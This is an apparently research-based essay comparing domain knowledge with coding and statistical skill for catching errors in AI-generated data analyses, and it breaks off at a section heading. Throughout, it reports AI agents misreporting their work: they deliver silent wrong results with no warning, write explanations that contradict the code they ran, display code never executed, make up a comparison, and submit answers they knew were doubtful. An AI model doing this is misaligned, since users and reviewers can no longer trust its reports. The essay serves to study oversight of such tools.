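# Domain knowledge or technical skill: which does more to catch errors in AI-generated data analyses?

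## What counts as catching an error, and what a reviewer can know

AI data analysis uses a language model, a program trained to produce text and code, to answer questions about data. A person types a question in ordinary language. The model writes code, runs it on a database or a file, and returns a number, a table or a chart with a written explanation. Many users are self-service users, who get their analyses without a data analyst and usually without reading any code.

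Some results in AI-generated data analyses are wrong, and a wrong result often looks just like a right one. People disagree about who is best placed to notice. Some favour the person who knows the business or science behind the data, while others favour the person who can read the code and judge the statistics. Still others think that each catches a different kind of error, or that neither catches enough. No published study appears to have measured both kinds of knowledge in the same people while they reviewed AI-generated analyses. The argument therefore draws on related studies, and its conclusions depend a good deal on what each study counted as catching an error.

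### From a question to an answer

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent (a language model that can take actions such as running code) that answers employees' questions about company data. The agent searches table descriptions and company documents for the right data, writes a query in SQL (the standard language for databases), runs it, inspects the results, and writes a summary that lists its assumptions. It has some 70,000 datasets to choose from, many of them near-duplicates that differ in, say, whether they include logged-out users. One query the company shows is more than 180 lines long.

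The agent also makes choices that the employee didn't specify. If the employee asks about business growth without giving dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. It also fixes some of its own mistakes. When a query returns zero rows, it looks for the faulty filter and tries again. This is useful, but it removes the errors that were easiest to see. A query that returns too many rows, neatly formatted, can go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues list several common faults that "can silently invalidate results", including missing values that the code does not handle and joins that match many rows to many rows.

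A silent error is a mistake in an analysis that runs without any failure message and yields a normal-looking result. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 runs in which an AI data agent had scored zero on standard tests. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. In one task, which required two top-five rankings side by side, the agent paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models, so the number of failures is a poor guide to the best current tools, and the share of failures that were silent is more interesting.

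A model's written explanation offers limited protection against errors, because the model generates it separately from the query. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes how an explanation can state that trial accounts were excluded when the query includes them. The paper also reports a test of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 100 database questions. When the model wrote SQL directly, 84 of the queries ran and 20 gave the reference answer. The true gap may well be narrower, since an audit cited in *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 52.8% of the answer key for the same question set. Even so, the fact that a query runs is weak evidence that it is right.

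### The knowledge a reviewer brings

Domain knowledge means knowing the business or scientific subject, including what the terms and columns mean, how things work there, and how large the numbers normally are. Technical skill combines coding skill, the ability to read and write analysis code, with statistical skill, the ability to choose and judge statistical methods. Data scientist Drew Conway made much the same division in 2010, in a widely known diagram of "hacking skills", mathematics and statistics, and "substantive expertise" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*). Practitioners recognise it too. In *Data Analytics on Online Labor Markets* (2017), 90% of interviewees said data scientists need statistical and mathematical skills, 75% named programming and 55% named domain knowledge.

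Real people often combine some domain knowledge with some technical skill. In Simply Statistics' *Interview with Drew Conway* (2012), Conway said that his years as an intelligence analyst had given him coding skill and subject expertise but hardly any formal statistics. For *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis* (2019), Wongsuphasawat, Liu and Heer interviewed 18 working analysts, 15 of whom were programmers. Nine worked within a single domain, seven were consultants who moved between domains, and two had done both. One consultant had seen unusually high counts in a product's usage data but did not know what they meant because he was not on the product's team.

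An analyst who stays with one team for years gains both domain knowledge and technical skill, and often learns what a column means by making a mistake with it. So if a study finds that experienced analysts catch more errors than beginners, we can't tell which kind of knowledge made the difference. Some facts are also hard to classify. For example, refunded orders stay in the orders table under a changed status, which is a fact about both the retailer and its database. Here it counts as domain knowledge because it concerns what the data mean.

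### Three errors at one retailer

Suppose a retailer's true revenue last quarter was 10.0 million. A manager asks an AI tool for the quarter's revenue by delivery region.

To find the regions, the tool joins the orders table to the shipments table. A join matches rows from two tables on something they share, here the order number. An order that shipped in two parcels matches two shipment rows, so it appears twice, each time at its full value. Orders worth 3.5 million shipped this way, which brings the total to 13.5 million. This is an implementation error, meaning that the code does not do what its writer intended. Spreadsheet researchers call it a device error.

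Now suppose the join is fine. The tool adds up every order placed in the quarter, including 0.5 million that the retailer later refunded, and reports 10.5 million. The code correctly performs the intended calculation, but that calculation uses the wrong definition of "revenue" for this company, so the mistake is a domain error.

Later the manager asks whether advertising raises sales. The tool finds that sales were 4% higher in weeks with 10% more advertising, and writes that spending 10% more will raise sales by 4%. But the retailer advertises most before Christmas, when people buy more anyway. Treating this correlation as an effect is a method error, meaning that the statistical procedure does not answer the question asked.

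| Error | From the number | From a description in words | From the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated orders (13.5 million) | Far too high, for anyone who knows a normal quarter | Little, unless the description mentions shipments and the reader knows that orders get split | The join adds rows before the sum |
| Refunded orders (10.5 million) | Next to nothing; it looks like a good quarter | "All orders placed", with no word about refunds | No filter on order status, which matters only to a reader who knows where refunds go |
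| Advertising (10% more spending, 4% more sales) | Perhaps a suspiciously large return | The step from "had higher sales" to "will raise sales" | No adjustment for the time of year |

Someone who looks only at the number is making a plausibility check. They compare the result with a prior, which is what they expected before seeing it, including a range of uncertainty. *Modeling Data Analytic Iteration With Probabilistic Outcome Sets* (Peng and Hicks, 2023) formalizes this comparison. Before running an analysis, analysts can all agree on which outputs are possible; revenue, for example, could be any amount from zero up. But they assign different probabilities to those outputs, so they differ on which results are expected and which are anomalies.

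Whether a reviewer notices a wrong figure depends heavily on how wide their prior is. Suppose the manager's prior is a bell curve centred on 10.0 million with a standard deviation of 0.5 million, so she is 95% sure the figure is between 9.0 and 11.0. She will certainly object to 13.5, which is seven standard deviations away, but not to 10.5, which is only one away. A new colleague with the same best guess but a standard deviation of 2.0 million would accept anything from about 6 to 14, including 13.5, and so would miss the duplicated orders. A reviewer would find 10.5 odd only if they already knew the quarter's revenue to within a few hundred thousand, in which case they would have little need for the tool.

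Peng and Hicks trace such expectations to familiarity with how the data were collected, knowledge of statistical techniques, and experience with computing. A plausibility check therefore depends on more than domain knowledge. Their definition of an informative analysis also explains why the advertising case is difficult. An analysis can distinguish between two hypotheses only if its expected output differs between them. The same 4% could appear whether advertising increases sales or Christmas increases both advertising and sales, so comparing it with a prior expectation does little to show which explanation is right.

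A procedure check means going through the steps that produced the result, whether they are written in code or in words. It can expose the refunds, as well as mistakes that have not yet done any damage. If no order had gone out in two parcels last quarter, the faulty join would have given exactly 10.0 million, but it would have failed the first time the warehouse split an order. Dutta and Moharir looked for cases like this. Between 46% and 59% of the model's correct answers, depending on the prompting method, rested on a computation that failed their checks, although that comes to only 11 to 13 answers per method.

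A reviewer can have access to the steps and still not understand them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that to notice a problem, a person must have access to the relevant cues, be able to detect them, and weigh them correctly. A self-service user who sees only "10.5 million" doesn't have access to the cues. If the same user is shown the SQL, the difficulty becomes detecting them.

### Detection rate and false alarms

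When the manager calls 13.5 million "too high", she has flagged the result but has not found the duplicated orders, and she might still persuade herself that it was a record quarter. According to *Perspective on Data Science* (2021), an unexpected result is as likely to come from a misunderstanding of the subject as from a software error. The detection rate is the share of errors present that a reviewer identifies, but studies differ in what they count as identifying an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) handles this well by recording separately whether a reviewer who rejected a wrong answer also named what was wrong with it.

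A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, which are correct results or steps that a reviewer calls wrong. If 20 of 100 analyses are wrong, a reviewer who objects to all 100 has a detection rate of 100% but also raises 80 false alarms. Her objections are useless because an analysis she objects to is still 20% likely to be wrong, the same as before she reviewed it. A second reviewer who catches 14 of the 20 errors and raises 8 false alarms is more useful, even though he misses 6 errors. An analysis is wrong 64% of the time when he objects (14 of 22) and about 8% of the time when he doesn't (6 of 78).

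*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. In this theory, a reviewer's sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the share of correct results that the reviewer rejects, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The second reviewer scores about 1.8. Reviewers who object equally often to right and wrong results score zero, however suspicious they are. The criterion is a separate measure of how readily a reviewer objects.

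AI reviewers vary both in how many errors they catch and in how often they reject correct work. Chen and colleagues had five language models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error (a mistake that researchers put in on purpose). The evidence against the error was always in view, and the models caught more than 99% of the errors. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of the steps. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), AI agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, which makes the 58.8% less impressive.

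Reviewers can also raise a false alarm by mistaking a different choice for an error. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. On trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than 10 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares, and either is defensible. Among agents that made the same choice, the span was a quarter of a point or less.

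### Catching an error and finishing a task

Much of the available evidence measures task success, meaning whether a person or a model ended up with the right answer, rather than detection or false alarms. Models with similar success rates can differ in how often they give wrong answers. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) tested models on questions about a simulated company's data, and GPT-5.5 answered 66.7% correctly while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 69.7%. But GPT-5.5 gave no wrong answers in 99 attempts, because whenever it failed, it had declined or reached a limit before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17. For a self-service user, that difference matters far more than the three points of accuracy.

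Noticing a problem does not guarantee a good result either. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data-agent company TextQL, built a simulated food delivery business with 235 database tables and set 210 tasks on it. One task asked how many location reports the couriers' app had sent. The app sent a report every half hour for idle couriers, but the database kept only one per hour. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap, wrote that its count did not establish the true number, and submitted the count anyway. A measure of task success would count this as a failure, even though the model had found the error.

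The same tests leave little doubt that strong models still make mistakes. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. The tasks are hard by design, so this figure doesn't measure how often models err on everyday questions, or show that people would do better. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), reanalyses by a language model landed within 0.20 of the published effect size in 65% of studies, and reanalyses by human researchers in 66%. These percentages measure agreement with published figures, which may themselves be wrong. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) likewise found that AI and human estimates were mostly close. The exception was one composite scale, where two different agents departed from human practice in the same direction, so a second AI opinion would not have exposed the difference. The apparent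 reason is that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey items than the human teams had chosen.

The size of a mistake doesn't indicate how easily a reviewer will spot it. In one task, Tomitsuka and colleagues asked whether discount offers had paid off, separately for members and non-members. Customers whose cards were declined lost their member benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed on the books for weeks. In 24 runs the model determined membership from the contract dates, which is a domain error, and in seven of those runs every other figure was right to within a few dollars. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the same mistake. It then compared its list of members with the orders that had received a member benefit, found 1,057 that did not match, and started again.

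## The case for domain knowledge

The case for domain knowledge is that someone who understands the business can catch some errors without reading code. The retailer's manager knows roughly what a normal quarter brings in, so she can object to an implausible revenue figure without asking how the tool produced it. She also knows that a refunded order isn't a sale, so she can object to a calculation that counts it as one, even when the resulting figure looks fine. Since the tool now writes the code, the argument goes, her most important contribution is her understanding of the business.

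### Numbers of the wrong size

In the earlier example, the manager's best guess was exactly right. Real guesses are usually off, and how far off they tend to be is a fair measure of how well someone knows the business. Ratios measure this better than amounts, because an error of a million is huge for a corner shop but small for a supermarket chain. We can therefore measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances.

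Let *s* be the standard deviation of a reader's prior on that scale. The manager has an *s* of 0.10, so two times in three her guess is within about 10% of the true revenue. A newcomer has an *s* of 0.50, so two times in three his guess is between 39% too low and 65% too high. Both are calibrated, meaning their guesses miss by as much as they expect. Each objects to any result more than 2*s* from their own guess.

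Suppose the tool reports *k* times the true revenue. On the log scale the result lies ln *k* above the truth, while the reader's guess lies some random distance from the truth, with standard deviation *s*. The gap between result and guess, measured in units of *s*, therefore follows a bell curve with its centre at ln *k* / *s* and a standard deviation of 1. The reader objects when that gap exceeds 2 in either direction, which happens with probability

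*P* = Φ(ln *k* / *s* − 2) + Φ(−ln *k* / *s* − 2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The duplicated orders raised the figure from 10.0 million to 13.5 million, so *k* = 1.35 and ln *k* = 0.30. For the manager, ln *k* / *s* is 3.0, so the probability of objecting is *P* = Φ(1.0) + Φ(−5.0), about 84%. For the newcomer, ln *k* / *s* is 0.6, so *P* = Φ(−1.4) + Φ(−2.6), about 8.5%. When the result is correct, ln *k* is zero and each of them objects with probability 2Φ(−2), about 4.6%.

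| Result | Manager objects (*s* = 0.10) | Newcomer objects (*s* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 million (correct) | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 10.5 million (refunds counted as sales) | 7% | 4.7% |
| 13.5 million (duplicated orders) | 84% | 8.5% |

The manager catches ten times as many of the duplicated-order errors without raising any more false alarms. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity (*d′*) is about 2.7 and his is 0.3. If 20 of every 100 results were 35% too high, about 82% of her objections would be correct, compared with about 32% of his.

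However, the manager is almost as unlikely as the newcomer to notice the refund error. A reader has an even chance of noticing an error when ln *k* equals 2*s*, which means a result 22% too high for the manager and 2.7 times the correct value for the newcomer. To have an even chance of noticing the refund error, she would need an *s* of about 0.024, which is about four times as precise as her current guesses. If she overestimated her precision, believing her *s* was 0.10 when it was really 0.20, she would object to 32% of correct results.

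Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed analysts forming an expectation and comparing the AI's output with it, often by eyeballing values or drawing on common knowledge. The analysts also added up rows by hand and looked up single values in the original table, which takes no knowledge of the subject.

The value of a plausibility check depends on how large the errors are, which few studies report. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) do so in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*. They asked Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, for 20 scripts to estimate a treatment effect in 7,700 simulated datasets. Three scripts failed to run. Of the 17 that ran, five had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, statisticians usually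 call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Another eight scripts were about as accurate as the middling entries from human statisticians, and the remaining four were less accurate but not absurdly wrong.

The five bad scripts contained technical mistakes, such as weighting the sample wrongly, but someone who had never heard of weighting could have rejected an effect of a thousand standard deviations. This supports the plausibility check, which works whatever the cause of the error. It is weaker evidence for domain knowledge, because the newcomer would have rejected the effect too. (The reported effects are averages over thousands of datasets, so some individual results may have looked ordinary.) With the values of *s* used above, the manager's advantage over the newcomer is greatest for results between about 20% too high and three times too high. The duplicated orders fall in that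 range, but many errors are smaller or far larger.

### Steps that use the wrong meaning

Catching small errors takes a different kind of domain knowledge, an understanding of what the data mean. If the tool describes its figure as the value of all orders placed, the manager can object that this includes refunded orders, whether refunds came to 5% of sales or 0.05%. But she can only rely on the description if it matches what the code did, and section one showed that it may not.

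Some of these facts exist only in the memory of the people who collected the data. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each spent about an hour analysing their own images with Claude Science, an AI agent for scientific work. The agent's quality checks flagged one participant's data. The participant knew that the antibody for one image channel had run out, which nobody could have learned from the code. The channel had therefore become a negative control (a comparison that should show no real signal), so the participant concluded that the warnings were correct. Another biologist gave the agent the names of four image channels, then realised from a preview that the order was wrong. A third asked why the agent was setting a threshold on DAPI, a stain that marks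 cell nuclei in general.

Participants didn't seem to need coding skill to assess an analysis. One, who gave the lowest possible rating for comfort with coding, looked at a check of the cell boundaries and said judging their accuracy would require other markers. All ten said an explanation and the code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. In this field, seeing a result usually means laying it over the tissue image, and it takes a biologist to judge whether the two agree.

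These examples show people using domain knowledge, but they don't show how often it catches errors. Hugie and colleagues didn't check whether the analyses were correct. They recorded only five of the ten participants drawing on prior knowledge, in 14 of 456 coded moments. One participant attributed some unusually large cells to the type of tissue, but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for finding cell boundaries. Domain knowledge can therefore also lead people to explain errors away. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, found that marketing and sales professionals often missed flaws that took no technical knowledge to recognise.

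A further worry is that models may be learning to avoid the errors that domain knowledge exposes. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sorts models' wrong answers to scientific data questions by type. Better models made fewer mistakes about what the question covered and which variables to use, which are close to domain errors, but mistakes about methods and how variables relate persisted. However, a biologist might well recognise some method errors without being able to say what was wrong with the statistics. Method errors made up 29.8% of the errors in biology, where models tended to apply a generic statistical procedure instead of the specialised analysis that the problem required. Learning how scientists use their terms also doesn't teach a model a particular retailer's rule about refunds.

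### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

The largest study supporting the case for domain knowledge measures task success. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Hitzig, Massenkoff and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If people and AI divide the work this way, knowing what to ask for should matter more than knowing how to code it.

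Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, rated each user's expertise at the task from transcripts that no researcher read, using a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the ratings on how precisely users framed their instructions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and catches a case the script gets wrong.

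The model also classified sessions by whether users had achieved their goals. A successful session counted as a verified success if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or the user's explicit approval. Hitzig and colleagues then compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work on the same subject and had a similar estimated value. They also separated users with software jobs from everyone else.

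| Outcome | Novices | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

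"Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the task seems to bring most of the benefit.

Occupation made much less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. In sessions that produced code, the figures were 34% and 29% for verified success, and 89% and 88% for at least partial success. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that success depends more on knowing a domain well than on being able to write code.

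The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. Two of the three signs of expertise involve checking, namely what users ask Claude to verify and who corrects whom. A user who spots a wrong figure and has it fixed tends to get a higher rating, and the fix also makes the session more likely to succeed. Someone who knows just as much but lets the figure pass will look less expert. Using these ratings to test whether knowledge helps people catch errors is close to circular, because catching errors counted as a sign of knowledge. Comparing similar tasks doesn't remove the problem.

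This expertise can also be technical. It is rated for each task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. The researchers' example of an expert conversation shows deep knowledge of a codebase. About 56% of sessions consisted of writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, and in much of that work the subject a user needs to know is software. Only 13% of sessions produced data analysis or prose.

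The comparison of occupations avoids some of this, since a job title is a rough sign of coding skill. But the model had to infer people's jobs from the transcripts and could do so for only about 70% of sessions. A lawyer who uses Claude Code is also probably not a typical lawyer. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that management skills may carry over to directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

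That second explanation points to a more serious problem for error detection. If the manager asks for revenue, receives 10.5 million and thanks the tool, her thanks count as evidence of success. Passing tests don't prove the figure is right either. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that tests stop being independent evidence when the AI has written both the tests and the code. A tool that takes revenue to mean all orders placed can write a test that makes the same assumption, and the test will pass.

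This could bias the results in either direction. If novices overlook more errors, more of their apparent successes are false, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. If experts ask for more tests, their sessions contain more evidence of success whether or not the results are right, and the true gap is narrower. The figures for troubled sessions are also hard to compare, because experts ran into trouble less often and their troubled sessions had roughly twice the estimated value of novices', which suggests harder problems. Hitzig and colleagues mention this as a reason for caution about the gap, but harder problems should make recovery less likely, so the difference probably hides some of the experts' advantage.

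People can also finish a task without fully understanding the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, a 2026 experiment, novices working with coding agents submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well.

The agents helped people complete the first task, but when the researchers accounted for that head start, agent users were worse at extending their code without help. A high success rate among people who can't code is therefore weak evidence that they would notice a wrong answer.

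### Outsiders who edit AI drafts

An experiment at IG, a British trading company, compared occupations more directly. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, asked three groups of employees to outline and then write articles for the company's website, and randomly chose who could use an AI tool. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026), the groups were 12 web analysts, whose job includes writing such articles; 26 marketing specialists; and 40 technology specialists, such as data scientists and software developers.

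With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality, with average grades of 4.12, 4.18 and 4.05 out of 5. Their articles differed more. Web analysts averaged 3.96 and marketing specialists 3.92, but technology specialists averaged only 3.42, even though they used the same tool and had plenty of technical skill.

The experiment measured how well people wrote articles, not how well they caught errors. Nobody planted errors in the drafts or counted how many errors people found, and technical skill helps little with writing. The company's head of research supplied the scoring chart, so the scores partly reflected what suited the company. The experiment also included only 12 web analysts, and the researchers designed it in 2024, when the tools were weaker.

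The interviews are more relevant to review because they show what people did with a draft they couldn't judge. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that marketing specialists could evaluate the AI's text and improve it. Technology specialists often made it worse by cutting passages that sounded like marketing, making articles too short for search engines to rank well, and removing the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist admitted not fully understanding what the tool was doing and adding "random stuff" to make the text sound more like marketing. In effect, the technology specialists raised false alarms and acted on them. A programmer would do the same to the retailer's revenue query by deleting a filter on order status because it seemed to serve no purpose.

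## The case for technical skill

A programmer who deletes the refund filter does harm because he doesn't know the business. The manager knows what every column means but can't follow the procedure, so if a join counts some orders twice, she can notice only if the total looks wrong. People who favour technical skill argue that many errors barely change the total, so only someone who can follow the procedure will find them. They add that experienced analysts know where analyses usually go wrong and check there even when the result seems fine.

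### Errors that leave a plausible answer

Someone who reads SQL can see a faulty join however much it changes the total. In the earlier example, orders worth 3.5 million had shipped in two parcels. If those orders had been worth only 0.3 million, the same join would give 10.3 million instead of 10.0 million. By the formula above, the manager would then object about 5.5% of the time, barely more often than the 4.6% for a correct result.

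Some answers are names rather than numbers, so nobody can check whether their size is plausible. Dutta and Moharir imagine an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, leaving out trial accounts. The tool names a region, but it may have added up revenue instead of averaging it, kept the trial accounts, or grouped customers by sales office. Each mistake would still produce the name of a real region, probably one that surprises nobody. Someone who can read the query, however, would see a sum where the question asked for an average. Another of their examples helps the technical case less, because the tool may use the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal quarter, and a coder new to the company might see nothing wrong.

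Experienced analysts learn to distrust certain steps. The table shows four of them, with invented figures for the retailer.

| Step | Mistake | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining tables | An order matches two shipments | Revenue of 10.3 million instead of 10.0 million | Count the rows before and after the join |
| Handling missing values | The code 99 means "age unknown" for 3% of customers, but the tool reads it as an age | Average age of 43.7 instead of 42.0 | List the most common and most extreme values |
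| Choosing a denominator | The tool divides 10.0 million by 100,000 orders instead of 80,000 customers | "Revenue per customer" of 100 instead of 125 | Count the distinct customers |
| Testing a prediction | The same customers appear in the data for building the model and the data for testing it, a problem known as leakage | The model looks more accurate than it will be for new customers | Look for customers who appear in both |

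A newcomer to retail could run all four checks without knowing what the results should be. The missing-value check takes a little judgement, because some customers really are 99 years old, but 3% of all customers can't be.

A wrong denominator can reverse a conclusion. In KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, the sales regions had between 1 and 15 years of data. Dividing each region's sales by its years of data overturned ChatGPT's headline result and put the western US first, at 290.9 against 245.0 for Asia-Pacific.

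Technical reviewers can also run the code on made-up data with a known answer. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, quote a researcher who did this with two small mock files. At the retailer, two orders worth 100 and 200 would be enough, with the second split between two parcels. The right total is 300, but the faulty join counts the second order twice and gives 500. This test works however little money the error involves, but the reviewer has to think of including a split order, which experience with joins teaches people to do.

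Yan and colleagues offer some evidence of what such checks can achieve without any knowledge of the business. They built a system called RADAR that inspects each step an AI agent takes. If the agent filters for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects the step. It also rejects a join between two tables if the agent hasn't specified how their rows should match. On the same tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors and the agent they had audited made 405. Among the answers that each system delivered, the share with a faulty transformation of the data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share that used the wrong scope or selection of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. RADAR also searches files differently, so the checks don't account for all of the improvement, and the comparison is between two programs, with no human reviewers. Still, checking the procedure seems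 to work much better against errors in how an agent handles data than against errors in which data it chooses.

### Reading the code and questioning the statistics

Some practitioners say they rely on reading what the AI produces. In a piece published by Boston University, the lead statistician on more than 30 cardiology studies says an AI pipeline worked because of instructions written "after reading almost every line in the output". The statistician had also spent years assembling cardiology datasets and documenting their variables, so domain knowledge may have helped too.

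An article in Quirk's, a market research publication, explains why data analysis needs an attentive reader. Software developers have compilers and automated tests that report errors, and an AI tool can use the same feedback to repair its code. But if a survey analysis reports the share of people who chose the two lowest ratings instead of the two highest, the software shows no error message.

The tool's explanation may not match the code, as section one described. KDnuggets examined a sentence in which ChatGPT gave one correct comparison between regions and made up another. In two runs, ChatGPT displayed code that it had never executed. Dutta and Moharir asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise its planned steps before writing SQL. Of 100 queries, 83 ran, but only 67 passed a test that the answer, the query and the summary agreed. With the two other prompting methods, as many queries passed this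 test as ran, so about one in five of the working queries (16 of 83) apparently did something other than what its summary described.

A reviewer needs statistical skill to spot an unsuitable analysis, because reading the code doesn't help much if the code runs that analysis correctly. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski shows this by giving Claude Code randomly generated data on 100 people and asking for interesting patterns. It reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, although the data contained no real relationship. The p-value was 0.019, which means a pattern at least this strong would appear 1.9% of the time if no real relationship existed.

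Claude's mistake was to pick out the strongest result from about 25 tests without accounting for the number of comparisons. If the tests are independent, the probability that pure noise produces at least one p-value of 0.019 or less is 1 − 0.981²⁵, or about 38%. When Kucharski asked whether the result was robust after so many comparisons, Claude multiplied the p-value by 25, got 0.475, and withdrew its conclusion. Domain knowledge might not have helped, because a sociologist could easily think of reasons why educated people have less leisure.

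But statistical skill might not have been enough either. In a new session with the same data, Claude reported that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. This pattern would have passed the correction that exposed the first one, because multiplying its p-value by 25 gives 0.0025, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Kucharski knew it was false because he had made the data himself. An ordinary reviewer would have needed fresh data to find out, or at least would have had to think of comparing the two sessions and notice that this pattern, though much stronger, was missing from the first.

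### How technical people check

In 2023, when AI tools were much weaker, Gu and colleagues observed 22 analysts checking AI-generated analyses. The analysts tended to start with what the tool had done, and checked whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. Those who didn't know Python could still check analyses written in it. Experience with other tools, such as SQL or Excel's built-in programming language, helped them follow the steps, and knowledge of data analysis was often essential. To check how the AI had grouped the data, for example, they had to understand what sums, averages and counts do. This suggests that knowing what each operation does to a table matters more to a reviewer than knowing how to write it in a particular language.

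A user study in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) comes closer to testing coding skill directly. Its 26 participants (nine SQL novices, ten intermediate users and seven experienced ones) tried to repair faulty queries written by AI models of the time. They repaired 56% correctly, including 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. Experienced users were much less likely than the others to use step-by-step explanations or diagrams of the query, and one said most errors could be found "at first glance". The paper doesn't break down success by skill level, so we can't tell whether this confidence was justified. Every query contained an error, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

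Being able to read code helps people catch errors only if they read it. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 506 researchers' accounts of a recent task in which they had used AI for programming. About 53% mentioned running the code to check it, 19% mentioned reading it, and 11% mentioned domain knowledge or intuition. One respondent admitted that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Researchers who mentioned reading the code did not have significantly more programming experience than those who didn't, and the number of checks people reported was unrelated to experience. More experienced programmers were more confident in their ability to evaluate the output, but confidence was not reliably related to the checks they described.

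This weakens the case for technical skill, but less than it first appears. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's checks worked, and two people can both say they read the code when only one of them would notice a bad join. It also covered only people who already programmed, with a median of six years' experience, so it can't compare them with people who don't. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier research in which novice students were the least likely to verify AI results. Perhaps experience changes people's checking habits early on but has little effect on them later.

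### Grades in a data science course

Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, asked what kind of experience helps people analyse data with AI. They studied 36 graduate students in a US course on data science for product managers, whose backgrounds ranged from engineering to non-technical subjects. The students completed four Python notebook assignments on data cleaning, exploratory analysis, simple machine learning and presenting findings. They could use the notebook's built-in Gemini assistant but not outside tools such as ChatGPT.

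Students with more technical experience got higher grades. Neither communication skill nor experience with language models significantly predicted grades. This counts against the idea that people who are good at talking to AI can do without technical knowledge.

However, a significant result for technical experience and a non-significant one for experience with language models don't show that technical experience matters more. The two effects could be similar in size even if only one reached significance. Testing the difference between them would be more informative, but with 36 students from a single course, even that test might not be conclusive.

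More importantly, grades don't measure how many errors students caught. A technically experienced student might earn a higher grade by noticing Gemini's mistakes, asking for a better analysis in the first place, or needing less help. Ma and colleagues combined experience with programming, data science and software tools into one measure, so we can't separate coding skill from statistical skill. They also didn't measure how well students knew the businesses behind the data. The study therefore gives some reason to value technical experience over experience with AI, but no way to compare technical experience with domain knowledge.

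*What You Need is What You Get* (2024) found a similar pattern in a small experiment on reading code. In it, 28 people took quizzes on code they had been exploring. Those with more programming experience scored higher and finished faster, while those more familiar with language models scored lower. The quizzes tested understanding rather than error detection, but a reviewer can hardly do a procedure check without understanding the code.

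### Consultants doing data scientists' work

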